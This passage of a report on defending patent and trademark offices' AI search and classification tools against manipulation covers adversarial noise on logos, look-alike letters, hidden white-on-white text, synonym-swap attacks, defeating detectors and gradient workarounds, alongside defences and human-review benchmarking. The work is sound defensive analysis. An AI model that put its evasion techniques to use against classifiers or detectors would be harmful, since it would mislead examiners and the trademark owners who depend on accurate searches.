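None of these steps undoes a restyling. Resizing a green fox, for example, doesn't change its colour. A second search that compares greyscale copies might recover some recoloured logos, but would require storing another embedding for every mark.

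### Cleaning up text

Text clean-up removes characters that readers cannot see and replaces look-alikes, such as a Cyrillic "о" inside an English word. Standard Unicode normalisation, which gives equivalent characters a single form, leaves the Cyrillic letter alone because it is a different letter, so the office also needs a table of look-alikes. It should apply the table only within words that are otherwise in Latin letters, or it will damage the Greek symbols in scientific terms.

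Teja, Yadagiri and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the Attack*, tested a classifier that separates AI-written news from human-written news. They cleaned up the text and also gave the classifier measurements of how much the clean-up had changed it, such as the number of edited characters. They compared it with a model trained on altered examples, setting both to mislabel 1% of human texts. When AI texts contained look-alike letters, the classifier detected 92.1% of them and the other model detected 43.5%. When AI texts were paraphrased, the figures were 85.4% and 51.2%.

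These gains are less certain than they look. The test set held only about 109 human texts, so the 1% error rate corresponds to a single text. Teja and colleagues give no result for the new method on unaltered text, and they leave testing against an attacker who deliberately keeps the measured changes small for later work.

A more elaborate clean-up rewrites the text before classification. Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, trained a language model to turn altered sentences back into the originals, including sentences from partway through an attack. They then fed the rewritten text to classifiers that they had not retrained. An attack that swapped synonyms in news articles to change their topic label failed on 73.0% of them, up from 18.2% without the rewriter. Accuracy on unaltered articles fell only slightly, from 94.9% to 94.7%. With the rewriter, synonym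 swapping failed on only 24.0% of short film reviews.

The rewriter took about 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a classifier retrained to resist attacks. Gupta and colleagues warn that someone could design an attack on the rewriter itself, but they did not design one. A patent office should give the rewritten copy only to the classifier, because a rewriter that turned "wetting agent" back into "surfactant" would change what a claim covers.

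The office can look for hidden text by comparing what its software extracts from a file with what a person sees. It turns each page into an image, reads the image with OCR and lines up the two texts. If OCR misreads 1% of words, a 5,000-word application will produce about 50 scattered mismatches, so simply counting mismatches is of little use. But a planted white-on-white sentence appears as a run of 15 or 20 extracted words that are missing from the OCR text. An attacker who knows about the check could put the sentence in visible small print instead, where a person might read it.

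### Combining searches that fail in different ways

A trademark office already has several ways to search: by picture, by design code and by word. Suppose a code search finds 70% of the known conflicts, whatever happens to the picture, and its misses are unrelated to those of the image search. In the earlier invented test, the image search found 80% of conflicts for unaltered logos, 50% for restyled ones and 5% under noise computed with full access. Together with the code search, these figures become

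1 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 94%, 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 85% and 1 − 0.95 × 0.3 = 71.5%

The drawback is that the examiner has a second list to read. The office should keep the lists separate, because if it averaged the scores, one badly misled model could push a mark down the combined list.

The calculation fails if both searches share a weakness. If the model that assigns the codes is built on the same network as the image search, one altered drawing might hide the earlier mark from that search and also give the examiner the wrong codes to search with. An adaptive test therefore has to attack all the searches at once.

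Adding more networks of the same kind is not enough to protect a model. The three-network similarity measure that Croce and colleagues tested failed almost as badly as ordinary CLIP, because the attacker computed noise to fool all three networks at once.

They got a better result by pairing an ordinary pornography detector with a version of CLIP trained to resist attacks, and rejecting a picture if either model flagged it. With noise at 8/255, the pair caught 91.0% of unsafe pictures, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary detector alone and 82.8% for the robust one. The pair also wrongly rejected 10.4% of unaltered safe pictures, up from 1.8% with the ordinary detector. The attacker in this test did not know the ordinary detector's final stage. An attacker who knows it can defeat that detector completely, so the pair can be relied on to catch only the 82.8% that the robust model catches alone.

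### Training on attacked pictures

Adversarial training changes the model itself. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ, the numbers a model learns, that give the lowest average loss *L*, a measure of error on pictures *x* with correct labels *y*. Adversarial training looks for the parameters that do best when each picture has been altered in the worst way the budget allows:

minimise over θ: average over (*x*, *y*) of [ max *L*(*f*θ(*x* + δ), *y*), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

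Each training step therefore contains a small attack. The computer first looks for the δ that raises the loss most, then adjusts θ to lower the loss on that altered picture. This takes several times as much computing as ordinary training.

An image search uses embeddings rather than labels. Croce and colleagues used a variant that trains a new model to give an altered picture the same embedding that the original CLIP gives the clean one, with the squared distance between the two embeddings as the loss. They started from existing CLIP models, trained them for two passes through a large collection of photographs with ε = 4/255, and published the resulting models, so an office need not repeat the training.

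The table compares one version of CLIP before and after this training. The attacks also used 4/255. The building searches are scored by mean average precision and the other tasks by percentage correct.

| Task | Ordinary, unaltered | Robust, unaltered | Ordinary, attacked | Robust, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more similar of two pictures | 87.2 | 90.6 | 0.0 | 74.3 |
| Find Oxford buildings | 44.7 | 42.2 | 0.9 | 33.4 |
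| Find Paris buildings | 74.6 | 64.1 | 2.4 | 58.6 |
| Name the object in a photograph | 71.8 | 62.6 | 0.0 | 23.4 |

The robust model agreed with people's similarity judgements more often than the ordinary one, even on unaltered pictures. Croce and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses patterns people don't notice and leaves those they do. But the robust model lost about a seventh of its precision on the Paris buildings, so an office might have to accept less precise results in exchange for this protection. The researchers didn't test the model on logos.

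Further tuning can improve a robust model on one task but make it worse at another. Tuning the robust model on human similarity judgements raised its score on those judgements to 95.3%, but lowered its precision on the Paris buildings from 64.1 to 57.8. An office that tuned a robust model on its own past refusals might likewise improve its performance on those refusals but make it a worse search tool.

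The training protects the model only against the kind of change it was trained on. Encouragingly, the robust model kept 66.1% accuracy on the similarity task when the noise was limited in total size instead of pixel by pixel, but a new colour scheme changes a logo far more than either limit allows. To protect against restyling, the office would need to train the model on restyled logos, which it could make with, for example, the program Yavuz and Kalkan used to recolour and rearrange shapes.

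Adversarial training has also worked poorly. Xiao, Wang and Gao (2023), in *Unsupervised Multi-Criteria Adversarial Detection in Deep Image Retrieval*, tried it on an image search system that reduces each picture to a short string of bits. Precision on unaltered pictures fell from 85.4 to 76.9, while precision under attack rose only from 3.3 to 13.0.

For text, Gupta and colleagues compared their rewriter with a classifier trained on altered sentences. The training only raised the share of news articles on which the synonym attack failed from 18.2% to 19.1%. One likely reason is that a fixed set of altered sentences covers few of the millions of rewordings available to an attacker.

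### What a mathematical guarantee covers

Adversarial training gives no proof that a stronger attack won't succeed. Randomised smoothing does, within limits. The office makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, and keeps the label that the classifier gives most often. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy gets this winning label, and pB the probability for the runner-up. No alteration of length less than

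R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can then change the result. The length of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the values. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the normal bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28.

With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.125 × 2.56, or about 0.32. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Spread evenly over them, a length of 0.32 allows each value to change by

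0.32 / √150,528 ≈ 0.0008, or about 0.2/255

Many of the attacks in earlier tests used 4/255, about twenty times as much. Covering changes that large with the same probabilities would require a σ of about 4.8, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. That much noise would hide the fox, and the classifier would lose its accuracy. Even at σ = 0.25, the classifier has to work on very grainy pictures. The office also has to estimate pA and pB, often from thousands of copies, so each classification takes thousands of times as much computation and the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong.

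This guarantee concerns a class label, such as the design code for a fox. A search needs a guarantee that the earlier mark stays among the results the examiner reads. Suppose embeddings have length 1 and no alteration within the budget can move the query's embedding by more than Δ. Each cosine similarity can then change by at most Δ. An earlier mark with similarity *s* is certain to stay in the first 50 if

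*s* − *t* > 2Δ

where *t* is the similarity of the 51st result. If the fox-and-mug mark scores 0.94 and the 51st result 0.80, Δ must be below 0.07. In a crowded part of the register, where hundreds of foxes score between 0.90 and 0.94, it would have to be far smaller.

Some networks are designed to limit how far a small change to an image can move its embedding. Croce and colleagues tested one, LipSim, and its precision on unaltered pictures of Oxford buildings was 14.7, compared with 44.7 for ordinary CLIP. An office that used LipSim could be certain about the effect of small changes, which few applicants would make, but it would miss many more conflicts every day.

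### Detecting suspicious inputs

A detector looks for signs of an attack without changing the model. Xiao and colleagues built one for their bit-string search from three checks. The first measured whether the query was unusually far from its best matches, because an untargeted attack tends to push a picture away from everything. The second measured how close the network's raw outputs were to exact bits before rounding, because targeted attacks push them unusually close. The third measured how much the output changed when they blurred the picture.

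When set to allow false alarms on 5% of pictures that weren't attacks, the detector missed at most 1.3% of attacks in three collections and at most 7.5% in a fourth. It took under 50 milliseconds per picture, which is fast enough for live searches.

They then attacked the detector with a program designed to fool the search and pass all three checks at once. The noise was strong, at 32/255, and the detector was set to allow 10% false alarms. It caught 73% of these attacks on average, ranging from 46% to 96% across the collections. A detector that relied on blurring alone caught under 2%. Blurring a logo and comparing the two results therefore protects an office only from attackers who don't know it uses that check.

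False alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from these percentages, because attacks are presumably rare. Suppose 300 of the 300,000 logos an office receives in a year carry computed noise. A detector that misses 1% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of unaltered logos would flag 297 altered logos and about 15,000 unaltered ones. Fewer than 2% of the flagged applicants would have done anything wrong. Since an alarm is such weak evidence of wrongdoing, it is a better reason to run another search with a cleaned-up picture than to accuse the applicant.

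Detectors for text have trouble with unfamiliar attacks. Chen and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise passages altered to rise in search results. A classifier trained on all three kinds of attack was right 98.0% of the time. One trained only on synonym swaps was right 49.9% of the time on passages with inserted sentences, no better than chance. A general grammar checker, which was not trained on any attacks, was right 73% of the time across the three kinds.

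The researchers also removed the flagged passages from search results and measured whether the ranking improved. They scored each query as 1 divided by the rank of the first relevant passage in the top ten results, then averaged the scores. The attacks lowered the average from 0.392 to 0.360, and the best detectors restored it to about 0.385. The grammar checker lowered it further, to 0.304, because it removed relevant passages too. Detectors that read the query along with the passage also harmed the ranking, because altered passages imitate relevant ones and the detectors had partly learned to recognise relevance. In a patent office, such a filter could remove the earlier patent that the examiner most needs to see, so a detector should mark suspicious documents and leave them in the list.

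### Why hiding the gradient fails

Some defences work only by disrupting the attacker's calculations. Rounding pixel values to 16 levels does this too, but it also gives some real protection, because a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same. For the same reason, the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so an attack program that relies on the gradient has no direction to follow. Testers may then conclude that the model is robust, although a change that moves enough pixels to the next level would still mislead it.

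Attackers can get around a rounding step by computing the gradient as if the step weren't there, which usually points in roughly the right direction. Xiao and colleagues used this method against their own detector. If the defence adds random changes, attackers can average the gradient over many of them. They can also attack without the defended model's gradient, either by computing the attack on a substitute model or by finding it through repeated queries.

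Defensive distillation, an early and well-known method, trained a model to be less sensitive to small changes in its input. Attackers soon defeated it, as Xiao and colleagues recount.

A model that withstands a weak attack may still fail against a more thorough one. In Xiao and colleagues' trial of adversarial training, the trained search scored 32.8 against an attack of 8 rounds but 13.0 against one of 100. Croce and colleagues' robust model kept its accuracy of 74.3% on the similarity task when they raised the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000, and a method that uses no gradient found no further failures with 5,000 queries per picture. An office should ask a supplier who advertises a robust model for results from similarly thorough attacks.

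### Limiting repeated queries

An attacker without access to the model needs many attempts, so an office can limit the number of attempts. With a limit of 50 uploads a day per account, the 200 queries that Zhou and colleagues used against a retailer's search would take four days. The 50,000 versions of a passage that Raval and Verma's program scored would take almost three years. The limit does not change the model's accuracy, but it inconveniences search firms that legitimately run hundreds of queries a day, so the office would need to give them higher limits under verified accounts.

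Query limits work better on a model that is already hard to mislead. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, the synonym attack averaged 334 queries per news article without the rewriter and 520 with it.

An attacker can open more accounts, and with 20 of them the attack takes less than a day instead of four. The office can respond by comparing new uploads with recent ones. Designers also upload several drafts of a logo, but those drafts look different from each other, so 200 images of a fox that differ by no more than 4/255 per pixel would be hard to explain as ordinary drafts. Hiding the similarity scores helps less, because Zhou and colleagues worked from the order of the results. No limit affects an attacker who practises on a public model or a commercial tool and submits only the finished drawing to the office.

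### Controlling the training data

Query limits also don't prevent errors in the training data from reaching the next model. The office can record where each label came from and who approved it, leave out corrections suggested by outsiders until staff have checked them, and limit how many examples any one account can contribute. It should also keep a test set that is labelled by trusted staff and never used for training. If a new model does worse on this set than the old one, the office can keep using the old one while it finds out why.

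Random checks can find widespread tampering without much staff time. If 1% of the suggested code changes are wrong on purpose, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of containing at least one. Checking the sample takes ten hours at two minutes per change. An attacker who knows about the check would concentrate on a single code, such as the one for foxes, so that the wrong changes are a tiny share of the total. The staff should also sample separately from any code with an unusual number of suggested changes.

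These controls delay the use of new data and discard some honest corrections. Nobody appears to have measured how much they would protect a trademark or patent classifier.

### Complexity, randomness, change and fixed traits

Agencies can also try to discourage gaming by making the model more complex, adding randomness, changing the model periodically, or relying on traits that applicants can't change. These measures work better against people who guess at the rules than against people who compute an attack.

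Using thousands of features in a model makes it harder for an investment adviser to guess which words on a form raise the risk score. It does not hinder a program that computes noise, as the failure of the three-network measure illustrates. The complexity also makes it harder for staff to notice that the model has gone wrong.

If an agency picks some businesses to inspect by lottery, no disclosure can reduce a business's risk of inspection to zero. Engstrom and colleagues similarly recommend reserving a random set of cases for humans to decide, to reveal when a model is making mistakes.

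Randomness inside a classifier is less attractive. Gupta and colleagues tested a method that classifies random samples of a text's words and combines the answers. It worked fairly well for sorting news by topic. The synonym attack failed on 52.6% of articles, and accuracy on unaltered text fell from 94.9% to 90.8%. On a task that required comparing two sentences, accuracy on unaltered text fell from 83.5% to 41.4%, where guessing would give about 33%. Patent classification is closer to sorting news, but random sampling might give two identical applications different codes, which the office would find hard to justify. If an office has several dissimilar searches, running all of them is better than choosing one at random.

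Changing the model periodically has a particular advantage in examination, because the applicant has to settle on a drawing when filing and the examiner may not search for several months. If the office replaces its model in the meantime, noise tuned to the old one may no longer work. The office would also have to compute new embeddings for the whole register, which could undo the effect of altered logos already stored there. But retraining the same network on nearly the same data may leave its weaknesses in place, so the office should check whether old attacks still succeed on the new model.

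Traits that applicants can't change, such as a food plant's past violations, are useful for predicting which businesses to inspect. But they can be unfair to a business that has improved. They also don't help in comparing two logos, because the legal question is about the marks and the goods. A better rule is to prefer information that is hard to fake, such as a patent's claims, or that comes from someone else, such as a customer's complaints.

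### Where a small office should start

An office with two or three technical staff can't do all of this at once. A sensible order would be:

1. Build the test set of known conflicts, because without it the staff can't tell whether any later step helped or did harm.
2. Add picture and text clean-up, and the comparison of extracted text with the visible page. A small team can do this without the model's supplier.
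3. Keep the code and word searches running alongside the image search. This mostly means resisting the temptation to save money by dropping them.
4. Put the training-data controls in place before the next retraining, since tampered labels are much harder to find afterwards.
5. Log queries to the public search, limit them, and look for series of near-identical uploads.
6. Ask the supplier for a version of the image model with adversarial training, and adopt it only if recall on unaltered logos stays acceptable.
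7. Add a detector once someone has time to deal with its alarms.

An office can wait to adopt certified models until they search as well as ordinary ones. An office that buys its model may have to take the sixth step earlier if its contract is due for renewal soon.

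## Setting up human review that does not depend on the model

No technical defence stops every attack, so offices also rely on their staff. The European Patent Office is introducing AI search tools, including PreSearch, while "leaving examiners firmly in control", according to epi Information's *Searching for prior art in the age of AI*. The law firm D Young & Co writes that the USPTO's Similarity Search leaves the detailed analysis of documents to the examiner.

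Both statements concern what examiners do with the documents they receive. An examiner can recognise a conflicting mark only if the search returns it.

In the invented test of an image search, the search finds half of the conflicts for restyled logos. An examiner who looks only at its results will miss the other half, even with perfect judgement. Finding those conflicts requires a search method that the altered drawing does not affect.

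### Other routes to the same mark

| Search | What the examiner puts in | What could still hide the earlier mark |
|---|---|---|
| Design codes | Codes chosen by looking at the drawing | A wrong code on the earlier mark |
| Words | The words as people would say them | The earlier mark has no words, or different ones |
| A different image model | The applicant's drawing | An alteration that misleads both models |
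| The same image model | The examiner's own sketch of a fox in a cup | The model is poor at this kind of logo |

Code searches and image searches complement each other because code searches compare what pictures represent, while image searches compare how they look. Beebe, Fromer and Stein, in *Trademark Law's View of the Image*, find that trademark practice favours subject matter over appearance when searching for similar marks. A code search for foxes finds both a realistic fox and a three-line cartoon fox. It misses a curled orange squirrel with nearly the same outline as the roaster's fox, but an image search might find it.

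The examiner should choose the codes from the drawing, without first looking at the codes already on the application. At the USPTO, Class ACT now assigns those codes, so a search that starts from them depends on a model.

Employees coded the marks that entered the database before 2026, so a code search among those marks is still largely independent of any model. Code searches of the whole database will become less independent each year as the share of marks coded by Class ACT grows. An office that wants to keep the code search independent could have staff code a random few per cent of new marks by hand and compare the results with the tool's.

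The order of the searches matters too. An examiner who has already scrolled through fifty fox images that don't conflict with the application may feel that the job is done. If the examiner runs the code and word searches first and records any conflicts before opening the image results, the model can only add to those findings.

### What happens when an applicant leaves things out

The closest evidence on human review of manipulated filings comes from patents. In *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities*, Choudhury, Starr and Agarwal (2020) studied what they call input incompleteness, where the text given to a model lacks information it needs. They note that the omission may be strategic, since the applicant writes the text and may not want the office to find the closest earlier patent.

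One study used observational data on patent examination and an experiment to test whether a searcher's knowledge of the technical field makes up for information missing from the search input. When the input was incomplete, the machine-learning search was biased towards earlier documents whose wording resembled the claims. Searchers needed domain expertise to find the most relevant documents.

For example, suppose the ice cream machine's claims describe "a rotating thermal body with a stationary removal edge" and never mention ice cream. A search on those words might return machines for cooling plastic film, because their patents use similar language. Someone who has worked with ice cream machines would recognise a freezing drum with a scraper and search for that. A reviewer of the plastic-film patents could not supply those terms, which the applicant left out.

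Choudhury and colleagues also found that "vintage-specific skills" matter. These are skills tied to a particular generation of technology. An examiner who knows freezers well may still get poor results from an unfamiliar search tool. An office that buys a new tool should therefore train its experts to use it, rather than assume that newer staff who are comfortable with the software can replace them.

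The study was published in 2020, before the USPTO released its present search tools, so its results can't be assumed to apply to them unchanged. Newer models are probably better at matching different words for the same thing. According to D Young & Co, Similarity Search also lets examiners apply their knowledge by restricting results by CPC code and choosing which passages of the application to search with. But if the application never says what the machine is for, choosing passages won't supply that information. An office could repeat the experiment with its own tool by giving examiners old applications, some with their claims reworded, and comparing specialists in the field with examiners from other units.

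Independent human review matters more as AI search becomes routine. According to National Law Review's *Patent Examiner AI Searches* (2025), the USPTO now requires an AI search in some examining units, and its chief information officer credited Similarity Search with 30% of references. Some examiners question the quality of its results. The 30% figure doesn't measure how much the tool adds, because examiners might have found many of the same documents without it. The share of references that only one kind of search found would be more useful.

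The USPTO has also tried sending AI search results to applicants before examination. Mondaq's *USPTO Launches AI-Assisted Automated Search Tool* describes a pilot, planned to start in October 2025 and last about six months, that used an internal tool to rank earlier patent documents. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026) calls the pilot the first of many similar programmes.

Applicants can use such results to narrow a claim or drop a hopeless application, but a dishonest applicant can also see which earlier patents the tool found and, if familiar with the field, which one it missed. That applicant would then know which words not to change. One set of results per application is far too little for an attack that needs hundreds of queries, but a company with hundreds of applications could collect many results. An examiner handling such a case should search in a different way, not just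 run the same tool again.

*How Can Innovation Screening Be Improved?*, by Zheng, used USPTO data to estimate that adding machine learning to human expertise could increase patent citations by up to 26%. Citations by later documents are a common measure of a patent's influence. The estimate is a reason to keep using models alongside human examiners, but it is weak evidence of how well the combination would resist manipulation, since past applicants presumably weren't writing to mislead a model the office had not yet adopted.

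### Do examiners keep looking?

An independent search is useful only if examiners still do it properly after a model has given them an answer. Engstrom and Ho say agencies should test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They also say agencies should test whether a "human in the loop" provides real oversight.

An office can test whether image search results discourage examiners from doing their own searches by using old applications that have a known conflict. It gives one group of examiners the image results with the conflicting mark removed, and gives another group no image results. Both groups can search by code and word. Neither group sees the conflicting mark in image results, so if the first group finds fewer conflicts, the results have discouraged them from looking.

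Suppose examiners without a list find the earlier mark in 60% of cases and examiners with the incomplete list find it in 35%. With 100 cases in each group, the margin of error on the 25-point difference is about 13 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

In the roaster's original calculation, the chance that the examiner misses the mark in the other searches was a guess of 20%. The staged test replaces it with 40% for examiners who have no list and 65% for those who do. An attempt to hide the fox-and-mug mark would then be worth

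0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 × $30,000 = $3,600 without a list, and 0.6 × 0.65 × 0.5 × $30,000 = $5,850 with one.

Only the second figure exceeds the specialist's $5,000 fee. On these numbers, overreliance alone makes the attack worth attempting.

Telling examiners to be careful is unlikely to close such a gap by itself. The office can change the task, for instance by asking examiners, before the system shows the image results, to record which codes and words they searched. It can also run a few staged cases every month and tell examiners afterwards what they missed.

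People outside the office can also help with the search. Lampe (2023), in *Crowdsourcing in patent examination*, starts from the hypothesis that examiners tend to search close to what they already know, called local search bias, and investigates outside searchers as a remedy. A three-year randomised field experiment, *Improving Scientific Judgments in Law and Government*, tested a related idea. The researchers recruited 336 prominent scientists to comment on US patent applications and sent their comments to the USPTO. Examiners who received comments searched more, cited more scientific literature and were less likely to grant the application at the first decision. However, the effects were substantially weaker, and the costs higher, than earlier writing had led the researchers to expect. Outside experts therefore make more sense for a few difficult or suspicious cases than as a routine check.

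### What people notice in an altered picture

Even if the search misses the earlier mark, an examiner might notice that something is wrong with the applicant's drawing. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) reports a test in which people labeled 50 images, half of them altered, as altered or clean. With changes of up to 16/255 per pixel, they identified 42% of the altered images. At 8/255, they identified 27.4% and mislabeled more of the clean images.

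These people knew that some images were altered and were looking for the alterations, while an examiner has no such warning. An office shouldn't count on examiners to spot the noise, even though it is probably easier to see on a logo's plain background than in a typical photograph.

How easily people can spot an altered image depends heavily on the attack. In a second test, ten people looked at 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, with all changes limited to 16/255. The researchers told them that half the images were altered, although all of them were, and asked them to pick the 20 most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one attack and about 30% of those from the two least visible attacks. An office that trains its staff on examples of one attack may teach them to recognise only that attack.

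An alteration meant to fool a computer may also change what the examiner sees. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues tested this with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They blurred pictures roughly as the eye does, then computed noise that made ten neural networks mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. The noise was strong, changing pixel values by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of random patterns, and the viewer pressed a button for "cat" or "dog".

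People made more mistakes on the altered pictures than on the originals. Noise can make any picture harder to see, so the researchers also tested the same noise upside down. This version caused fewer mistakes, which suggests that the pattern itself influenced people. In another condition, neither of the available answers was correct. For example, people might see an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and have to choose between cat and dog. They chose the class the noise was aimed at more often than chance.

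An examiner works under very different conditions. In an earlier version of the paper, Elsayed and colleagues (2018) write that the true class usually remained obvious when people looked for longer. They suggest that the extra time lets the brain go back over the picture and reason about it. A few pictures were still misleading, including one of a cat that looked like a dog.

In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) followed this up with viewers who had no time limit. When people sorted pictures of cats and dogs, they were wrong 13.5% of the time on altered pictures and 8.9% on pictures with the same noise flipped. The researchers accept that the noise may have caused part of this difference by covering useful details.

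In three further experiments, each with almost 400 people, the researchers showed two versions of one picture side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. The versions differed only in faint noise, at most 16/255. People chose the version that the networks rated as more cat-like only about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. At 2/255, the bias was about 2 to 3 points, according to *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, a talk on the research.

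*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, however, reports that such agreement between people and networks was weak and varied a lot between people and images. It fell almost to chance when the researchers controlled for details such as the answer choices. They attribute much of the remaining agreement to educated guesses based on superficial features such as colour.

The small biases appeared when people had to choose between two nearly identical pictures and had little else to go on. An examiner comparing the roaster's fox with the fox-and-mug mark has both pictures on the screen, as much time as the workload allows and the option of asking a colleague. Faint noise is unlikely to make the two foxes look unrelated. Time pressure might make the noise slightly more effective, but the main problem is still that the examiner may never see the second fox.

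### Examiners as an imperfect yardstick

To measure a model against human examiners, an office has to know how reliable the examiners are. Beebe, Fromer and Stein used machine-learning models to check the USPTO's decisions on marks that consist of images, and concluded that the decisions are systematically inconsistent. The office routinely refuses a mark as confusingly similar to an earlier one, even though it has registered numerous others that are more confusingly similar to that earlier mark.

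The researchers' finding relies on models to measure similarity, and those models have weaknesses too. Some apparent inconsistencies may also have a legal reason that isn't visible in the pictures, such as an agreement between the two owners. But thousands of judgements about what shoppers might confuse are unlikely to be perfectly consistent. The researchers propose a test that explicitly considers both appearance and meaning, which could make the decisions easier to compare.

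An office can measure its own consistency by giving two examiners the same 100 pairs of marks. Suppose each would refuse registration in 30 of them, and they agree on 80 of the 100. If they had decided at random at those rates, they would still have agreed on

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58%

of the pairs. They are 22 points above chance out of a possible 42, or about halfway to perfect agreement.

With that much disagreement, a difference between a model-assisted decision and an unassisted one may only reflect which examiner made each one. The office should measure the search separately from the judgement. It records which earlier marks each search found, mixes the two lists, and has a panel of three examiners decide which marks conflict with the application. The panel doesn't know which search found which mark. Its majority can still be wrong, but it is equally likely to be wrong about marks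 from either search.

### Deciding some cases without the model

Engstrom and Ho propose prospective benchmarking, in which an agency that adopts a model reserves a random set of new cases for people to decide in the conventional way, and compares the results with those of model-assisted decisions. For the USPTO, they suggest switching off a trademark search system for a random set of applications. At the SEC, investigators would fully investigate some advisers without seeing their risk scores. Engstrom and Ho knew of no serious attempt to compare the SEC model's flags with an investigator's own assessment, especially for advisers the model had not flagged.

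Random selection makes the comparison fair. Engstrom and Ho describe how the Social Security Administration compared branches that had volunteered to use a tool with branches that had refused. Branches that volunteer may have keener managers, who would have improved the work anyway. Random selection removes this difference. It also protects against manipulation, because an applicant can't design a filing to avoid a check that the office assigns at random after the filing arrives.

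They see several other advantages. Repeated benchmarks can reveal when applicants have adapted to the model, and provide data for updating it. An agency can also use a benchmark to hold a contractor to a standard, even when the contractor keeps the technical details secret. Regular searching by hand also keeps examiners in practice.

Reviewers who have worked with a model for years may come to look for the same things it does. Their hand searches would then miss what the model misses, making the model appear better than it is. Engstrom and Ho recommend including reviewers who gained substantial experience before the office adopted the model. If the office waits ten years to run its first benchmark, those reviewers may all have retired.

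Reviewers may also have a stake in the result. Those who fear for their jobs might search unusually hard, while those who like the tool might do just enough to agree with it. Engstrom and Ho reply that unusually thorough searches are still useful because they reveal errors the agency can correct. They suggest that reviewers work in teams to make it harder for anyone to skimp.

### How many searches a benchmark needs

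Engstrom and Ho do not say how many cases to reserve, and the number depends on what the office compares. Comparing only the refusal rates of applications examined with and without the model would require a very large sample. Suppose examiners refuse about 13% of applications for likelihood of confusion, and the model causes them to miss conflicts in a further 0.5% of all applications. The office would need roughly 70,000 applications in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

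Comparing hand searches with model-assisted searches takes far fewer applications if both are done on the same ones. One examiner searches by hand and records the result, and then another examines the application with the model. The office counts the conflicts that only the hand search found. The final decision can draw on both searches, so no applicant or trademark owner loses the benefit of the better one.

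Suppose 1 application in 200 has a conflict that the model-assisted search misses. The chance that a random application has none is 0.995, and the chance that *n* random applications all have none is 0.995ⁿ. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one, the office needs

1 − 0.995ⁿ ≥ 0.95, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 = 597.6

or 598 hand searches. This assumes that a hand search always finds the conflict when there is one. If it finds only 80% of them, the chance per application falls from 0.005 to 0.8 × 0.005 = 0.004, and the office needs 748.

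If the office does 748 hand searches and finds nothing that the model missed, it can be fairly confident that the model misses a conflict in fewer than 1 in 200 applications, but not that it misses none. Finding one or two missed conflicts would prove that the model misses some, but would give only a rough estimate of how often. To estimate a rate of 0.5% to within a quarter of a percentage point, the office would need about 3,060 applications, even with perfect hand searches.

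The 80% is itself an assumption, but the office can check it from the overlap between the two searches. Suppose it examines 1,000 applications both ways and the panel confirms these conflicts:

| Found by | Conflicts |
|---|---|
| Both searches | 76 |
| The model-assisted search only | 19 |
| The hand search only | 4 |

The model-assisted search found 95 conflicts, and the hand search found 76 of those, or 80%. If the hand search also finds 80% of the conflicts that the model misses, then the four conflicts that only the hand search found imply that the model missed about five, or 1 in 200 applications, including one that neither search found.

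That estimate is too low if the same marks are hard for both searches. An abstract swirl, for example, may have no obvious design code and may also confuse an image model. Seeding the benchmark cases with copies of old applications that have known conflicts would help show how often this happens.

The four conflicts that only the hand search found may all be ordinary misses by the model. To check for manipulation, the office can have a designer redraw each applicant's logo from scratch and search with the new drawing. If the earlier mark then appears near the top of the results, something in the original file misled the model, though the cause could be a compression fault rather than an attacker. Redrawing wouldn't expose a restyled logo, because the designer would copy the new colours too.

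### Looking where manipulation is likely

Random samples are poor at catching a single bulk filer. If a filing service submits 200 altered logos to an office that receives 824,000 filings a year, about as many as the USPTO, a random sample of 748 filings has only about a 17% chance of including any of them.

The office should therefore also choose some applications because they look unusual. Good candidates include:

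- several applications from one filer whose drawings contain similar faint patterns;
- logos for which the image search gives very different results after clean-up;
- applications with a vague description of a clear picture;
- patent applications whose claims avoid naming the product.

If 20% of one filer's applications contain a hidden conflict and hand searches find 80% of hidden conflicts, searching 18 of that filer's applications by hand gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The office must keep these results separate from the random sample, because combining them would make manipulation look far more common than it is.

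### Keeping a record of what the examiner saw

When an office learns that it has registered a conflicting mark, it needs to know whether the search failed or the examiner made a mistake. The file should therefore record the picture and words the examiner searched with, any filters, the model version, the ranked results and how far down the examiner read. Design Vision already adds the filters and results to the file of a US design application. Fifty results take very little storage if the office saves only their registration numbers.

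The record lets the office distinguish cases that otherwise look the same. If the fox-and-mug mark was twelfth on the list and the examiner opened it, the two people disagree about whether the marks conflict, and a better model wouldn't help. If it was twelfth and the examiner stopped at ten, the office may need to change its instructions or allow more time. If it was 400th, the office has reason to test the model with that drawing.

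The office can learn of a missed conflict when the owner of an earlier mark opposes an application or goes to court, or when an examiner working on another case finds two registered marks that should not coexist. It should trace each case back to the recorded search and add it to the test set. These cases overrepresent large brands that pay someone to watch for conflicts, and they often come to light years late, so they can't replace the random sample. But they include conflicts that every search in the office missed, which a benchmark alone can't find.

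### The cost, and what it buys

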